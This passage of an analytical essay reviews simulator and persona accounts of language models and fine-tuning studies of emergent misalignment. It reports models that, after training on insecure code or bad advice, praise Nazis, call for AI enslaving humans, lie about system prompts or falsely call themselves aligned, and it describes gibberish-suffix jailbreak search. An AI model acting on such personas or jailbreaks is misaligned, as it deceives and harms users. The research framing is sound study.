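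Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) developed a related idea in *Role Play with Large Language Models*, published in *Nature* the following year. They wanted to describe chatbots in everyday psychological terms without attributing to them human characteristics they lack. On their account, a chatbot that seems to deceive its user, or seems to be self-aware, is playing a character who is deceptive or self-aware. The preprint compares this to the game of 20 questions. A person answering the questions picks an object first and then answers truthfully. A chatbot doesn't have to pick an object, because its answers only need to be consistent with the earlier ones. Each answer rules out some of the objects it could still name at the end. In the same way, the chatbot keeps a range of possible characters open, and the conversation narrows the range.

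If this is right, a user who returns to the same point in the game and asks again for the secret object should sometimes get a different answer, whereas an honest human player would normally give the same one. Shanahan and colleagues add that they do not mean to imply that the model explicitly represents these characters. In MacCorquodale and Meehl's terms, their account summarises behaviour without positing anything inside the model.

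### Good prediction and good simulation

The AI safety researcher Beth Barnes, in *'simulator' framing and confusions about LLMs*, doubted that the word "simulator" adds much to saying that the model predicts which word would come next in the training data. Barnes had met people who took the word too literally. Some suggested that a hacker could get a computer's secrets without breaking in, by having a future model simulate a terminal on it. But the model would not have been trained on that computer's contents, so at best it would produce what such a text would contain if it had appeared in the training data, and a person might well have made that text up. The same applies to asking a model for the results of an expensive experiment that nobody has run.

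In another example, a prompt introduced a blog post about language models but included only its title, "The Future Of NLP", then asked what the post said about the history of the field. The model answered that the post described the rapid evolution of natural language processing over the past few decades. Barnes suggests that the training data contained many documents with missing text, for instance because the text was in an image, so continuing as if the text were there is a reasonable prediction. One advocate of the simulator analogy had apparently argued that no training could teach a model to distinguish a post it had read from one it had invented, since it simulates someone reading a post in both cases. Barnes disagreed, because copying a sentence from the prompt and inventing one are quite different computations. A commenter who seems to have been that advocate replied that they had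 misunderstood which kind of invention Barnes meant. The analogy did lead to a definite, though probably false, claim about how the model works internally.

*Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame*, from February 2023, objects on more technical grounds that a model can predict text very well and still be bad at producing it. Suppose we add to a good model's vocabulary a symbol that never occurs in real text, give it a 1% chance at every step, and have the model repeat it forever once it appears. This raises the model's prediction loss on real text by only log₂(1/0.99) = 0.0145 bits per word, because the symbol never appears there to start the repetition. When the model writes 1,000 words of its own, however, the chance of avoiding the symbol is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, so almost every long text it writes will degenerate into repetition that no person would have written.

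As a second example, suppose that every training document opens with a code computed from the passage after it, by a procedure that is easy to run forwards but practically impossible to reverse. A model reading a real document can check that the code and the passage match, but when it writes its own document, it has to produce the code first and then can't find a passage that fits. The model could therefore detect that it was reading its own output and do anything from then on, without lowering its score at predicting real documents at all.

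Both models are artificial, and a perfect predictor would not have the problem. But real models get stuck in loops that are very rare in human writing, and the post tentatively attributes this to the same gap. So a model's excellent predictions don't guarantee that a long story it tells will stay realistic. Barnes likewise expected errors to build up in long texts until the model was continuing something unlike anything in its training data.

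The post also objects that a prediction doesn't correspond to one simulated world. Given the opening of a news story in which John McCain has been seen tending bar at a seedy nightclub, one OpenAI model assigned a probability of about 90% to the text being from *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper. The opening gave it almost no basis for identifying which of the paper's writers wrote the story, or when. A commenter replied that they had always taken "simulation" to cover a range of possible worlds, which narrows as the prompt supplies more information. This reading is close to the game of 20 questions and removes most of the disagreement, but it also makes the simulator much more like the plain predictor it was supposed to improve on.

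### Spock reviews a film that doesn't exist

*You're not a simulation, 'cause you're hallucinating* (2023) contains the critics' best example. Its author made up some film titles and asked ChatGPT for reviews of them by fictional characters known for telling the truth, such as Spock from *Star Trek*. The characters reviewed the films as though they had seen them, whereas someone who thought of ChatGPT as a simulator might expect an honest Spock to say he had never heard of the film. Such reviews are what one would expect from the training data, since people who haven't seen a film rarely post to say so, and almost nobody asks about films that don't exist.

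In the comments, one reader suggested that ChatGPT was simulating Spock, himself fictional, in a world where the film is real. Another took a request for a review to imply that the reviewer had watched the film. Both readings are sensible, and a human writer would probably have done the same as ChatGPT. But the first commenter admitted that such reframing is possible "in essentially all cases", so it can't count as evidence for the analogy.

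This defence can be tested, though. One test would be to put Spock in a scene where the ship's computer has just reported that no such film exists, then have a crewmate ask for his opinion of it. If Spock still praises the camerawork, the defence has failed. Another of the post's examples is harder to defend in this way. ChatGPT would not make up details about one imaginary website, but did so confidently when asked to compare it with a second imaginary one. The character was the same helpful assistant both times, and only the form of the question had changed. People online usually answer a question comparing two sites only when they know both.

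Defenders of the simulator view mostly made the more modest claim that it had corrected worse mistakes. One commenter on Barnes's post said the view's main value was in stopping people from treating GPT-3 as a rational agent with a goal. It had also countered the opposite belief, that such models are "stochastic parrots" that string words together without any model of the world. A commenter on *Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame* pointed out that talking about prediction causes its own confusions, such as whether GPT is an agent that wants to predict well. The post's author agreed that the simulator view had probably improved people's thinking on average. This is a good reason to teach the analogy to beginners, but because the comparison was with worse analogies, it can't show that the simulator view predicts anything the plain baseline doesn't.

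"Simulators" also appeared before ChatGPT. One commenter noted that a model fine-tuned to answer questions looks very much like an oracle, which janus had said GPT-3 was not. Anyone applying the analogy to today's assistants had to explain how post-training affects a simulator.

### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model* (February 2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah distinguish the language model from "the Assistant", the character whose lines the model writes in a conversation with a user. They think it is risky to attribute beliefs and goals to the language model but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, as one would to a character in a novel. All three work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and they do not claim that the basic idea is original.

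The formal statement of *the persona selection model* has four steps. In pre-training, the language model learns to produce many personas, and with them a range of hypotheses about what the Assistant might be like, such as helpful, rude or manipulative. Each example in post-training then serves as evidence. If the Assistant answers prompt *x* with *y* in the example, hypotheses that predict *y* gain weight and the others lose it. Training still leaves a range of possible Assistants, so chance and the content of the prompt continue to affect which one appears. Finally, the way to predict what the system will do is to ask what the Assistant would do.

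The second step gives a rule for predicting the effects of training. Ask what sort of character would give this answer to this prompt, and expect training on the example to make the Assistant more like that character. In symbols, the weight of a character *c* after training is proportional to its earlier weight times the probability that *c* would give the answer:

*P*(*c* | *x*, *y*) ∝ *P*(*c*) · *P*(*y* | *x*, *c*)

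Marks and colleagues apply the rule to system prompts, the instructions a developer gives a chatbot before a conversation starts. A developer who wants the prompt kept secret could train the chatbot to tell users either that it has no system prompt or that it can't disclose it. Both answers keep the secret, but the first is a lie, so the rule implies that training on it will make the Assistant more willing to lie elsewhere.

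To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a candid Assistant starts with a weight of 90% and a deceptive one with 10%. The candid one would deny having a system prompt 2% of the time, and the deceptive one 40% of the time. After one example of such a denial, the weights are in the ratio 0.9 × 0.02 to 0.1 × 0.4, so the deceptive Assistant's weight rises to 69%. If the example is instead a polite refusal, which the candid Assistant would give 60% of the time and the deceptive one 40%, the deceptive Assistant's weight falls to 7%.

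The rule's predictions depend on which characters we include and how much weight each starts with. We could add a third character, an Assistant that sincerely doesn't know about its system prompt and so denies having one 90% of the time. If it starts with 10% of the weight, taken from the candid Assistant, then after the same lie it has 62% and the deceptive Assistant has only 27%. We would then mainly expect an Assistant that is ignorant of its own circumstances. Nobody has measured the weights in a real model, so two people could apply the rule to the same training data and make different predictions.

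Emergent misalignment is the broad misbehaviour that can follow fine-tuning on insecure code. A commenter on the persona selection model wrote that if it had never appeared, supporters could have explained its absence by saying that most people who write insecure code are careless and well-meaning. One of the model's authors replied that the code in question looks too blatant for that explanation, and that the absence of emergent misalignment could not sensibly have counted in the theory's favour, though it wouldn't have been strong evidence against the theory either. On that reading, the theory made emergent misalignment more likely without ruling out its absence. The commenter proposed that supporters state such predictions before anyone knows the result.

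### What the persona account rules out

Marks and colleagues limit what their account (the persona account, for short) covers. They don't claim that the Assistant explains everything the system does, that post-training teaches no new skills, that the Assistant is the same in every conversation, or that the model always stays in character. When researchers asked a chatbot to repeat a word such as "company" many times, it eventually began to produce text resembling its training data. When Claude Opus 4.5 was sent a message containing only a placeholder for a prompt, it replied with computer code. Marks and colleagues treat both as cases where the model has stopped playing the Assistant. These limits are honest and reasonable, but each one also removes a way to show that the account is wrong.

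The evidence so far suggests that the Assistant has something in common, inside the model, with the characters of pre-training, and that post-training did not build it from scratch. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions for character traits found early in pre-training still steer the finished assistant. Marks and colleagues point out a possible bias, since the parts of a model that survive from pre-training may also be the parts that researchers find easiest to interpret.

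Behaviour could also count against the persona account, if an assistant acted in ways that no person or fictional character would. Marks and colleagues cite many cases where assistants do act like people or characters. Claude Sonnet 4.5, explaining why humans crave sugar, wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a half-finished sentence about hiding its secret goal, it supplied the goal of making paperclips, a stock example in stories about AI takeover. Such cases make it unlikely that developers deliberately instilled everything an assistant does during post-training. But they don't favour the persona account over the plain baseline, because the phrase "our ancestors" also appears in articles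 about sugar, and paperclips appear in texts about AIs with secret goals.

### Mistakes that no character would make

Marks and colleagues also discuss what they call complicating evidence. Language models with advanced mathematical skills have stated that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and have miscounted the letter R in "strawberry". Claude Haiku 4.5, when asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, concluded in its reasoning that it does. It then began its answer by calling the equation incorrect, reversed itself in the next line, and apologised for the confusion, which people on the internet don't often do.

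They defend the persona account by arguing that the model is trying to play the Assistant and failing. They ask us to imagine a character in a story who says that water boils at 50°C. The author may want the character to be wrong, may not know the right temperature, or may be using the sentence for another purpose, such as sending a coded message. In their view, only the third would be evidence against the persona account. They attribute the strawberry error to ignorance in the underlying model. For 3 + 5 = 8, they guess that the model has two conflicting ideas of the Assistant, as a knowledgeable helper and as someone who says "no" to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic, perhaps because these look like trick questions.

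This defence is fair when it is supported by evidence other than the error it is meant to explain. We can easily check the strawberry case by asking the same model to count the letters as a pirate, as a schoolteacher, and in a worksheet with no persona. If it gets the count wrong every time, the limitation belongs to the underlying model and we learn nothing about the Assistant. If only the Assistant gets it wrong, the underlying model's ignorance can't explain the error. The explanation of 3 + 5 = 8 needs a different check, because the model's reasoning contained the right answer. If the model went wrong because it expected a trick question, it should do better when the user explains that a six-year-old wants to know, and just as badly on spelling questions that look like tricks.

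Researchers can use automated search to find strings of gibberish that make an assistant comply with harmful requests. The search looks for strings that make the reply open with something like "Sure, here's". Once a reply has begun that way, the most plausible character is one who goes on to help. Marks and colleagues have better independent support here, since users can get much the same effect by writing the opening words themselves. This persona account doesn't explain why the gibberish produces the "Sure", so Marks and colleagues compare the string to a drink that intoxicates the story's author.

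Without checks like these, the defence would make the account fit any result. Someone could interpret human-like behaviour as the model playing a human-like character, and behaviour unlike any human's as the model playing one badly. Marks and colleagues partly guard against this by saying that the account predicts human-like intentions, while the execution depends on the model's abilities. That helps only if people can identify the intention separately from the execution. A coded message would clearly have a different purpose, but most odd behaviour is harder to classify, so someone would have to say in advance what else would count.

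### The coin that favours dice

In one experiment, Marks and colleagues wrote the start of a user's message and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue it, instead of having the model reply as the Assistant. In the message, the user offers two tasks and flips a coin to choose between them. The task for heads is to work out the probability of rolling a total of 7 with two dice, and the task for tails is to write a program that calculates how much poison to put in a city's water supply. The message breaks off just before the user announces the result. Earlier tests had identified the dice problem as one of the model's most preferred tasks and the poisoning program as one of its least preferred.

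A coin flip doesn't depend on which task follows it, so a good simulator of users with coins should write "heads" and "tails" about equally often. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%, with the rest going to other continuations. Marks and colleagues repeated the test with 50 prompts, pairing each of five preferred tasks with each of five dispreferred ones and swapping which task went with heads, to control for a general bias towards writing "heads". The outcome paired with the preferred task was still much more likely. In the pre-trained model from which Anthropic had made Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two outcomes were typically about equally likely, so the preference came from later training.

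The user is speaking here, but the Assistant's preferences still affect the result. This rules out the strictest version of the simulator view, which holds that an assistant is still a pure text predictor that has only learned which character to play. Several other views remain possible.

One extreme view pictures the language model as a "shoggoth", a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction that people in AI draw wearing a friendly mask. On this view, the model has goals of its own, possibly very alien ones, and plays the Assistant only as long as doing so serves those goals. It is like an actor who could, in the middle of *Hamlet*, have the prince argue for higher pay for actors. At the other extreme, the model is like an operating system or the laws of physics. It has no goals, and any goals belong to the characters it simulates.

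Marks and colleagues describe an intermediate view in which a "router", a simple mechanism, switches between characters. For example, a model might be able to play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops at 2020. If developers train it to deny knowledge of the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to play Alice most of the time and Bob whenever the Olympics come up. The user would be misled even though neither character lied. In another view, called "narrative", the model simulates a whole story whose plot has a direction that no character intends, as when a novel's helpful hero is destined to become corrupt.

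Each of the main views can explain the coin result. On the shoggoth view, the language model has taken on preferences that match the Assistant's. On the narrative view, it has learned to tell stories in which things go the way the Assistant would like. On the operating system view, the Assistant's traits could have spread to everything the model writes, including the user's lines. Marks and colleagues offer all three explanations and conclude that their observations give little reason to favour one view over another.

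That is expected of explanations that came after the result, but they make different predictions for experiments beyond the 50 prompts. Suppose the story contains no Assistant, and two villagers flip a coin to decide whether a pleasant job or a cruel one gets done. Leaked traits should bias this coin too, but a plot that favours the Assistant gives no reason to expect a bias. Or suppose the prompt describes an Assistant who loathes arithmetic and would rather write poetry. A plot that favours this Assistant should produce the poem, but traits leaked from the original Assistant should still favour the arithmetic. The shoggoth view is harder to test, because a language model with unknown goals could do almost anything. Its supporters would have to specify those goals before it could predict how any particular coin would land.

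### Whether more training will weaken the account

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the persona account is. They call their discussion of the rival pictures especially informal, note that agency has no well-established definition, and list what exactly a persona is among the open problems. They think the account works partly because post-training adds little that is new, but the evidence on that is mixed. In one study they cite, language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in the pre-training data. In another, small models fine-tuned on difficult chess puzzles seemed to learn to solve them from scratch. Programs with no pre-training have also learned to play Go better than any human, so that skill cannot have come from a character learned from text.

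Developers now do far more reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever succeeds. Marks and colleagues expect that further growth in this training will give models more opportunity to develop goals that belong to no persona. Post-training grew substantially during 2025, and they had not found the account of models as simulators of characters a worse guide that year. But they describe this as an intuition and think the account could become much less useful.

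*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts that the account is roughly true today but argues that it will fail for much more capable systems. A model that reasons at length before it answers can propose a solution, write "wait", propose a different one, and pick the best. None of these steps requires a character. The persona can influence which solutions the model proposes and which one it picks, so that a kind robot fetching coffee doesn't choose to kick a baby out of its way. But reinforcement learning improves the search for solutions itself, and may eventually produce a system more intelligent than anyone in the training data. The model would then have no example of how a kind person with such abilities behaves, and would have to extrapolate. A commenter replied that traits strengthened throughout training should mostly persist, because there is no threshold at which a model has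 to start inferring its character from scratch.

Another critic, in the comments on the persona selection model, expects reinforcement learning to distort the Assistant gradually until it resembles no character in the training data. One of the authors compared this to the forelimbs of mammals, which evolved from the same ancestral limb into wings, flippers and hands. A supporter could still call the result a persona, but knowing about characters in books would no longer help predict it. People could test for this by forecasting the behaviour of successive models from the Assistant's character, before seeing any results, and counting how many bits the forecasts save over a plain baseline. If the critics are right, the saving should shrink as reinforcement learning increases.

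## The persona account tested by fine-tuning experiments

Researchers have tested the persona account most thoroughly on emergent misalignment. According to this account, a model fine-tuned to write as someone who does one kind of bad thing starts to write as someone who does many kinds.

### Insecure code and its controls

In the original experiment, Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no comment or warning (*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, 2026). The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as they expected. But when users asked about other things, it also asserted that AIs should enslave humans, gave illegal advice and praised Nazi ideology. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, says in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent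 misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning* that when they asked the model which historical figures it would invite to a dinner party, it listed leading Nazis and explained each choice in detail.

On eight selected questions, none of them about code, 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. These rates depend heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) points out that the rate for GPT-4o was only 6% on a wider set of 48 questions.

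The effect disappeared when the researchers trained the model on secure answers to coding requests. It also largely disappeared when they kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for a vulnerability, for instance to show to a computer security class. Bad code alone was therefore not enough to produce the effect. Betley and colleagues suggest that it depends on the assistant's apparent intent. This fits the persona account's rule for weighing characters. A well-meaning assistant would rarely put a flaw in a beginner's program without mentioning it. But it would readily write the same flawed code for a teacher who asked for it, so the teaching examples are hardly evidence of bad character.

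The teaching control is less clear-cut than it first seemed. Nadaf repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a smaller open model, and found misaligned answers in 1.8 to 5.2% of cases after training on insecure code and in 4.5 to 8.0% after training on the teaching version, so the teaching version produced, if anything, more misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the teaching data. The model behaved well on the usual questions but became misaligned when the prompt said that the task was for educational purposes, as the training prompts had.

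### Who predicted it?

The vocabulary of simulators and characters had been in use since 2022, but nobody seems to have used it to predict emergent misalignment before the first report of it in February 2025. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) mentions a pre-registered survey in which experts failed to predict the result. Evans told 80,000 Hours that the researchers had described the experiment to people without revealing that the outcome was surprising, and that they did not expect it. He also knew of no theory or conceptual argument that had implied it.

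Evans calls this "a little survey", so it is only a rough guide to what the field believed. It still counts against some simulator supporters' current claim that the result was obvious. The experiment was cheap, and those supporters could have run it a year earlier. When Marks and colleagues published the persona selection model in February 2026, emergent misalignment was already one of the main things it had to explain, so in Dellsén's terms the model accommodated the result.

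The persona account did better in later experiments, which tested two predictions that could have failed. The account implies that a model should already contain representations of characters before any post-training, and *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* tested this. The account also led another group to try building a good character into a model from the start of pre-training.

### Inoculation prompting

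A third example is inoculation prompting. When developers can't avoid some bad examples in their training data, they add to each of those examples an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour or says it is acceptable. They remove the instruction before deploying the model. By the persona account's rule, this should help, because an assistant that writes insecure code on request reveals little about its character. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) found that inoculation reduced misaligned answers from 4.75% to 0.0% in one model trained on insecure code.

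The prediction wasn't very risky, though. The teaching control had already shown that changing the request can remove most of the effect, and inoculation prompting applies the same idea with a fixed instruction. Anyone who knew about the control could have expected inoculation to work without thinking about characters.

Dubiński and colleagues then found that an inoculated model passes the usual tests but becomes misaligned again when given the inoculation prompt. The persona account can explain this, since the instruction was present whenever the model practised behaving badly. But harmless prompts with a similar form also triggered the misalignment, and so did prompts with the opposite meaning. If the prompt works by evoking a character, an instruction to behave well should make a bad character less likely. The result is less surprising if we expect the model to act as it did on similar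 training prompts.

The same thing happens when developers dilute bad data with good. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. Misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% on the usual questions, but rose to 22.3% when the system prompt asked for answers formatted as a Python string. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest was safe recipes without fish. This model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip.

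Dubiński and colleagues describe such models as having "conditional personas". The phrase fits the facts, but they chose which prompts to test by their resemblance to the training prompts. The idea of a character is more useful for describing the models' answers, because these were often worse than anything in the training data and had nothing to do with recipes or code.

### Persona features inside models

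If fine-tuning brings out a character that the model could already produce, researchers should be able to find something inside the model that corresponds to it. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many separate features, to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after harmful fine-tuning. Several features seemed to correspond to misaligned characters, and the one they called the "toxic persona" feature had the strongest control over the misbehaviour. They could also use it to predict whether a model would turn out misaligned. The written reasoning of some models also suggested that they were adopting a character. Evans mentions an OpenAI model that, before misbehaving, sometimes wrote that it needed to adopt a "bad boy persona".

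In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) applied Wang's method to four open models. They fine-tuned one version of each model on harmful advice and another on good advice from the same field, to cancel out changes due to the subject alone. They picked about 30 features per model whose descriptions suggested jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation or the like, and steered along them in the well-behaved versions. In Gemma 3 27B, steering along one feature produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. Steering in the opposite direction reduced the rate to about 1% in some misaligned models.

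They also ran a control to test whether the descriptions helped in choosing features. In three of the models, they steered along 50 features picked at random from those that fine-tuning had changed most. At the best setting, these caused misaligned answers between 0.06% and 0.20% of the time on average, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the features chosen by description. So a suggestive description did help find features that cause misaligned answers, although only a fifth of the chosen ones did so. How much fine-tuning had changed a feature did not predict how well it steered. The successful features did not all describe one villain. The three strongest in Gemma 2 led to dreams of world domination, lectures on how men and women ought to behave, and calls for mass mobilisation.

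To find out where the features came from, Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that activated the features most strongly. Many were stories about villains and domination, much as the persona account would suggest. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably make a model misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. The persona account can sensibly explain this difference, because a villainous answer from the Assistant is evidence that the Assistant is a villain, while a story about a villain is not. Something in the phrasing of the machine-written text may also have been responsible. Fine-tuning on villainous answers written by people, in the same question-and-answer format, would help to separate the two explanations.

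*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* examines when such directions first appear. The researchers took copies of the model OLMo-3-7B saved at 17 points in its pre-training, and had each copy continue text about a character called Alex, who meant to cause harm in some prompts and was harmless in others. The average difference in activations between the two kinds of prompt gave them a direction for "evil", and they found directions for sycophancy, rudeness and humour in a similar way. The first usable directions appeared after 0.22% of pre-training, but they pointed only roughly the same way as the final ones, with a cosine similarity of about 0.3, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Humour had barely emerged by the end. A model can therefore have a direction for evil long before anyone fine-tunes it on insecure code. Nadaf tested whether fine-tuning uses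 that direction.

### Removing the persona before it forms

Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct write answers with a neutral prompt. Nadaf then ran each answer through the model twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that described the same speaker as cautious. The answer was identical both times, so the difference in activations reflected how the prompt described the speaker. Nadaf did this in four fields, including code, and for each field kept a subspace, meaning the group of four directions that captured most of the difference.

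The subspaces from different fields overlapped by 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, where chance would give less than 0.001. Most of what they shared lay outside the directions for writing style, which suggests that the overlap reflects more than tone of voice. Nadaf saved the result before running the fine-tuning experiments it was meant to explain.

In the main experiment, Nadaf fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing the persona subspace from its activations at every step. None of the model's 2,100 answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 27.7% without the removal and 27.5% when Nadaf removed a random subspace of the same size instead. Nadaf also added the persona subspace to the original model, which had not been trained on the bad advice. As the strength increased, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and then 45.4%. Adding a random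 direction of the same length had no effect.

This is the best evidence for the persona account so far, because Nadaf found the subspace using only descriptions of speakers, and it controlled the outcome of a later experiment. But removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, which was giving bad advice in the training field. Its score on that measure fell from 90% to zero, far more than the 5-point loss Nadaf had set as the limit beforehand.

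This makes the result harder to interpret. Removing the subspace may have blocked what turns one kind of bad advice into general misbehaviour. Or it may have left the model unable to write as any reckless speaker, so that it never learned the bad advice and had nothing to generalise. Nadaf did not run the measurement that would distinguish these explanations. The random control is also imperfect, because it matched the number of directions removed but not how much of the model's activity they carried. When Nadaf removed the subspace only after fine-tuning, misalignment fell by about a third. Either most of the misalignment reached the model's answers by other routes, or the removal was weaker at that stage.

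Nadaf tested another consequence of the idea that training examples are evidence about character. Bad advice in four fields should be stronger evidence about the adviser than the same amount in one field. On the main measure, which tracks the probability the model assigns to misaligned answers, spreading the data increased the effect, but by much less than the size Nadaf had set in advance. On a broader version of the measure, spreading the data reduced the effect. The share of misaligned answers was 26.9% with four fields and 15.4% on average with one, a difference that could be due to chance.

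All of this evidence comes from one model. Vetter and colleagues' steering results cover three other model families or sizes, which makes it less likely that this model is a special case, but they steered the models only after training.

### Distance from the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that talk of evil personas obscures a simpler pattern. They predict a fine-tuned model's behaviour on a prompt from how closely the prompt resembles the training data. This is nearly a quantitative version of the plain baseline.

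They ran 822 prompts from real users through each model before fine-tuning, and recorded the activations at the last word of each prompt. They also averaged the activations for all the prompts in the harmful training set. If *h* is the list of activations for one prompt and *m* is the average, the distance between them is

distance = 1 − (*h*·*m*) / (‖*h*‖ ‖*m*‖)

where ‖*h*‖ is the length of *h*. The distance is 0 if *h* and *m* point the same way and 1 if they are perpendicular. After fine-tuning, another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for "evilness". Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73, where −1 would mean that a closer prompt always drew a worse answer. Before fine-tuning it was only −0.07, so the closer prompts weren't simply the ones that draw bad answers from any model.

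The figure of −0.73 somewhat overstates the correlation. Activations differ between the network's layers, and Li and colleagues report the layer with the strongest correlation in each case. They also averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, which smooths out much of the noise in individual answers. The pattern does, however, appear in many of the other layers. The results for medical, financial and sports advice are also harder to interpret, because prompts close to those datasets tended to be open-ended, which leaves more room for a bad answer. There was no such overlap with insecure code.

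Li and colleagues then compared fine-tuned models with models that were only told to be evil in the system prompt. On a broader set of prompts, the average correlation was −0.75 for four models fine-tuned on insecure code and −0.08 for the same models with the evil prompt. They conclude that fine-tuning does not give a model a general evil persona, because an evil character should be evil everywhere.

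The averages make the comparison look more decisive than it is. With the evil prompt, the four correlations ranged from −0.66 to +0.69, so there was hardly a typical pattern for comparison. An evil system prompt is also present in every conversation, whereas Marks and colleagues expect a fine-tuned model's character to vary with the prompt. Evans also describes a mixture in which the old helpful persona still appears much of the time, even in answer to the same question. So Li and colleagues have good evidence against the idea that the model's character changes completely and permanently, but few supporters of the persona account now defend that idea.

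The distance account also doesn't explain why some datasets cause misalignment or what form it takes, which the persona account was meant to explain. In the original experiment, the secure and insecure answers respond to the same coding requests. Distances measured from the requests are therefore the same for both datasets, yet only the insecure answers lead to misalignment. We can use distance to predict where harm will appear only if we already know that the data are harmful. We also can't use it to predict what form the harm will take. A model that acts as in similar training examples should write flawed code, or perhaps give careless answers, but there is no obvious reason for it to suggest inviting Nazis to dinner.

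Li and colleagues found a case where distance also fails to predict how evil the answers are. They added one or a few random fragments of text to the end of the eight original questions, which hardly changed their meaning. The evilness of the answers changed a great deal, but its correlation with distance was close to zero, between −0.06 and −0.12. They could predict the changes moderately well from a direction fitted to the fine-tuned model's earlier scores, with correlations from 0.53 to 0.75, but this requires first observing the fine-tuned model misbehave. The persona account doesn't readily explain the changes either, because a few random characters at the end of a question would give a person little reason to act differently.

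The format of the training data also affects emergent misalignment. Some researchers have caused it by fine-tuning models on unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Li and colleagues rewrote these conversations so that the user asked for a function called `preferred_music_style()` and the model returned the same sentence as code. They did something similar with bad medical advice, and turned insecure code into written advice. Across their tests, changing the format while keeping the content reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. A character's tastes should be the same in either format, so a supporter of the persona account has to add that code is weaker evidence about the Assistant's tastes than conversation is.

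### Harmful models that call themselves aligned

A persona is supposed to have consistent traits. Someone who gives harmful advice because of their character should also recognise that advice as their own, or at least describe themselves in a way that fits. To test this, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct on six harmful datasets. They showed each resulting model descriptions of an aligned AI and a misaligned AI and asked which it resembled more, repeating the question 150 times.

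The models trained on risky financial advice, bad medical advice and dangerous sports tips behaved as the persona account would lead us to expect. They gave harmful answers and chose the misaligned AI in 96 to 100% of trials. The models trained on insecure code, security advice and legal advice also gave harmful answers, but they chose the aligned AI in every trial. The worst of their ten answers to each question was harmful for 65%, 97% and 92% of the 350 questions, respectively. Weckauff and colleagues call the first group coherent personas and the second inverted personas.

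In another test, each model received one of its own answers and an alternative, and had to pick the one it would be more likely to give. The financial model picked its own very harmful answers 99% of the time. The insecure-code model picked its own harmless answers 97% of the time but its own very harmful ones only 14% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

A supporter could reply that the inverted models are playing a liar, since a malicious character might claim to be harmless. This looks like the kind of rescue Popper objected to, but it has some support from the data. The financial, medical and sports datasets contain openly harmful advice, while the insecure code hides its flaws and the legal and security answers come from a collection of subtly harmful advice. People who hide the harm they do are more likely to deny it. There is also a subtle version of the medical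 data. If this explanation is right, a model trained on it should call itself aligned, unlike the model trained on the openly harmful version.

One result counts against the liar explanation. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that a model rates itself as fully misaligned, the original model scored 0.04 and the inverted ones scored 0.28 to 0.41. A consistent liar would have scored near 0. Weckauff and colleagues suggest instead that some datasets strengthen the traits behind harmful behaviour without much affecting those behind self-description. In a preliminary analysis, they found that the directions for the two were nearly perpendicular in every model. They may well be right, but the more independently such traits vary, the less we can infer about one from another, and such inferences were the reason for talking about characters.

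*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) uses the same vocabulary to make a different claim. On the persona account, the model keeps its set of characters, and fine-tuning changes which one plays the Assistant. Costa and Vicente think that fine-tuning degrades the characters themselves. They had models from four families fill in questionnaires while playing various characters. After harmful fine-tuning, the answers moved towards the ends of the scale, and the same character answered the same question less consistently. In one large model, the activations for different characters also spread over fewer dimensions than before.

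Fine-tuning could change which character a model plays, make the characters themselves worse, or do both. If only the choice of character has changed, a misaligned model asked to play a patient schoolteacher should do so as well as before. If the characters have become worse, the teacher should be cruder, and the results of Costa and Vicente favour this. A researcher who says that emergent misalignment "involves personas" could mean either change.

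### When the training method matters

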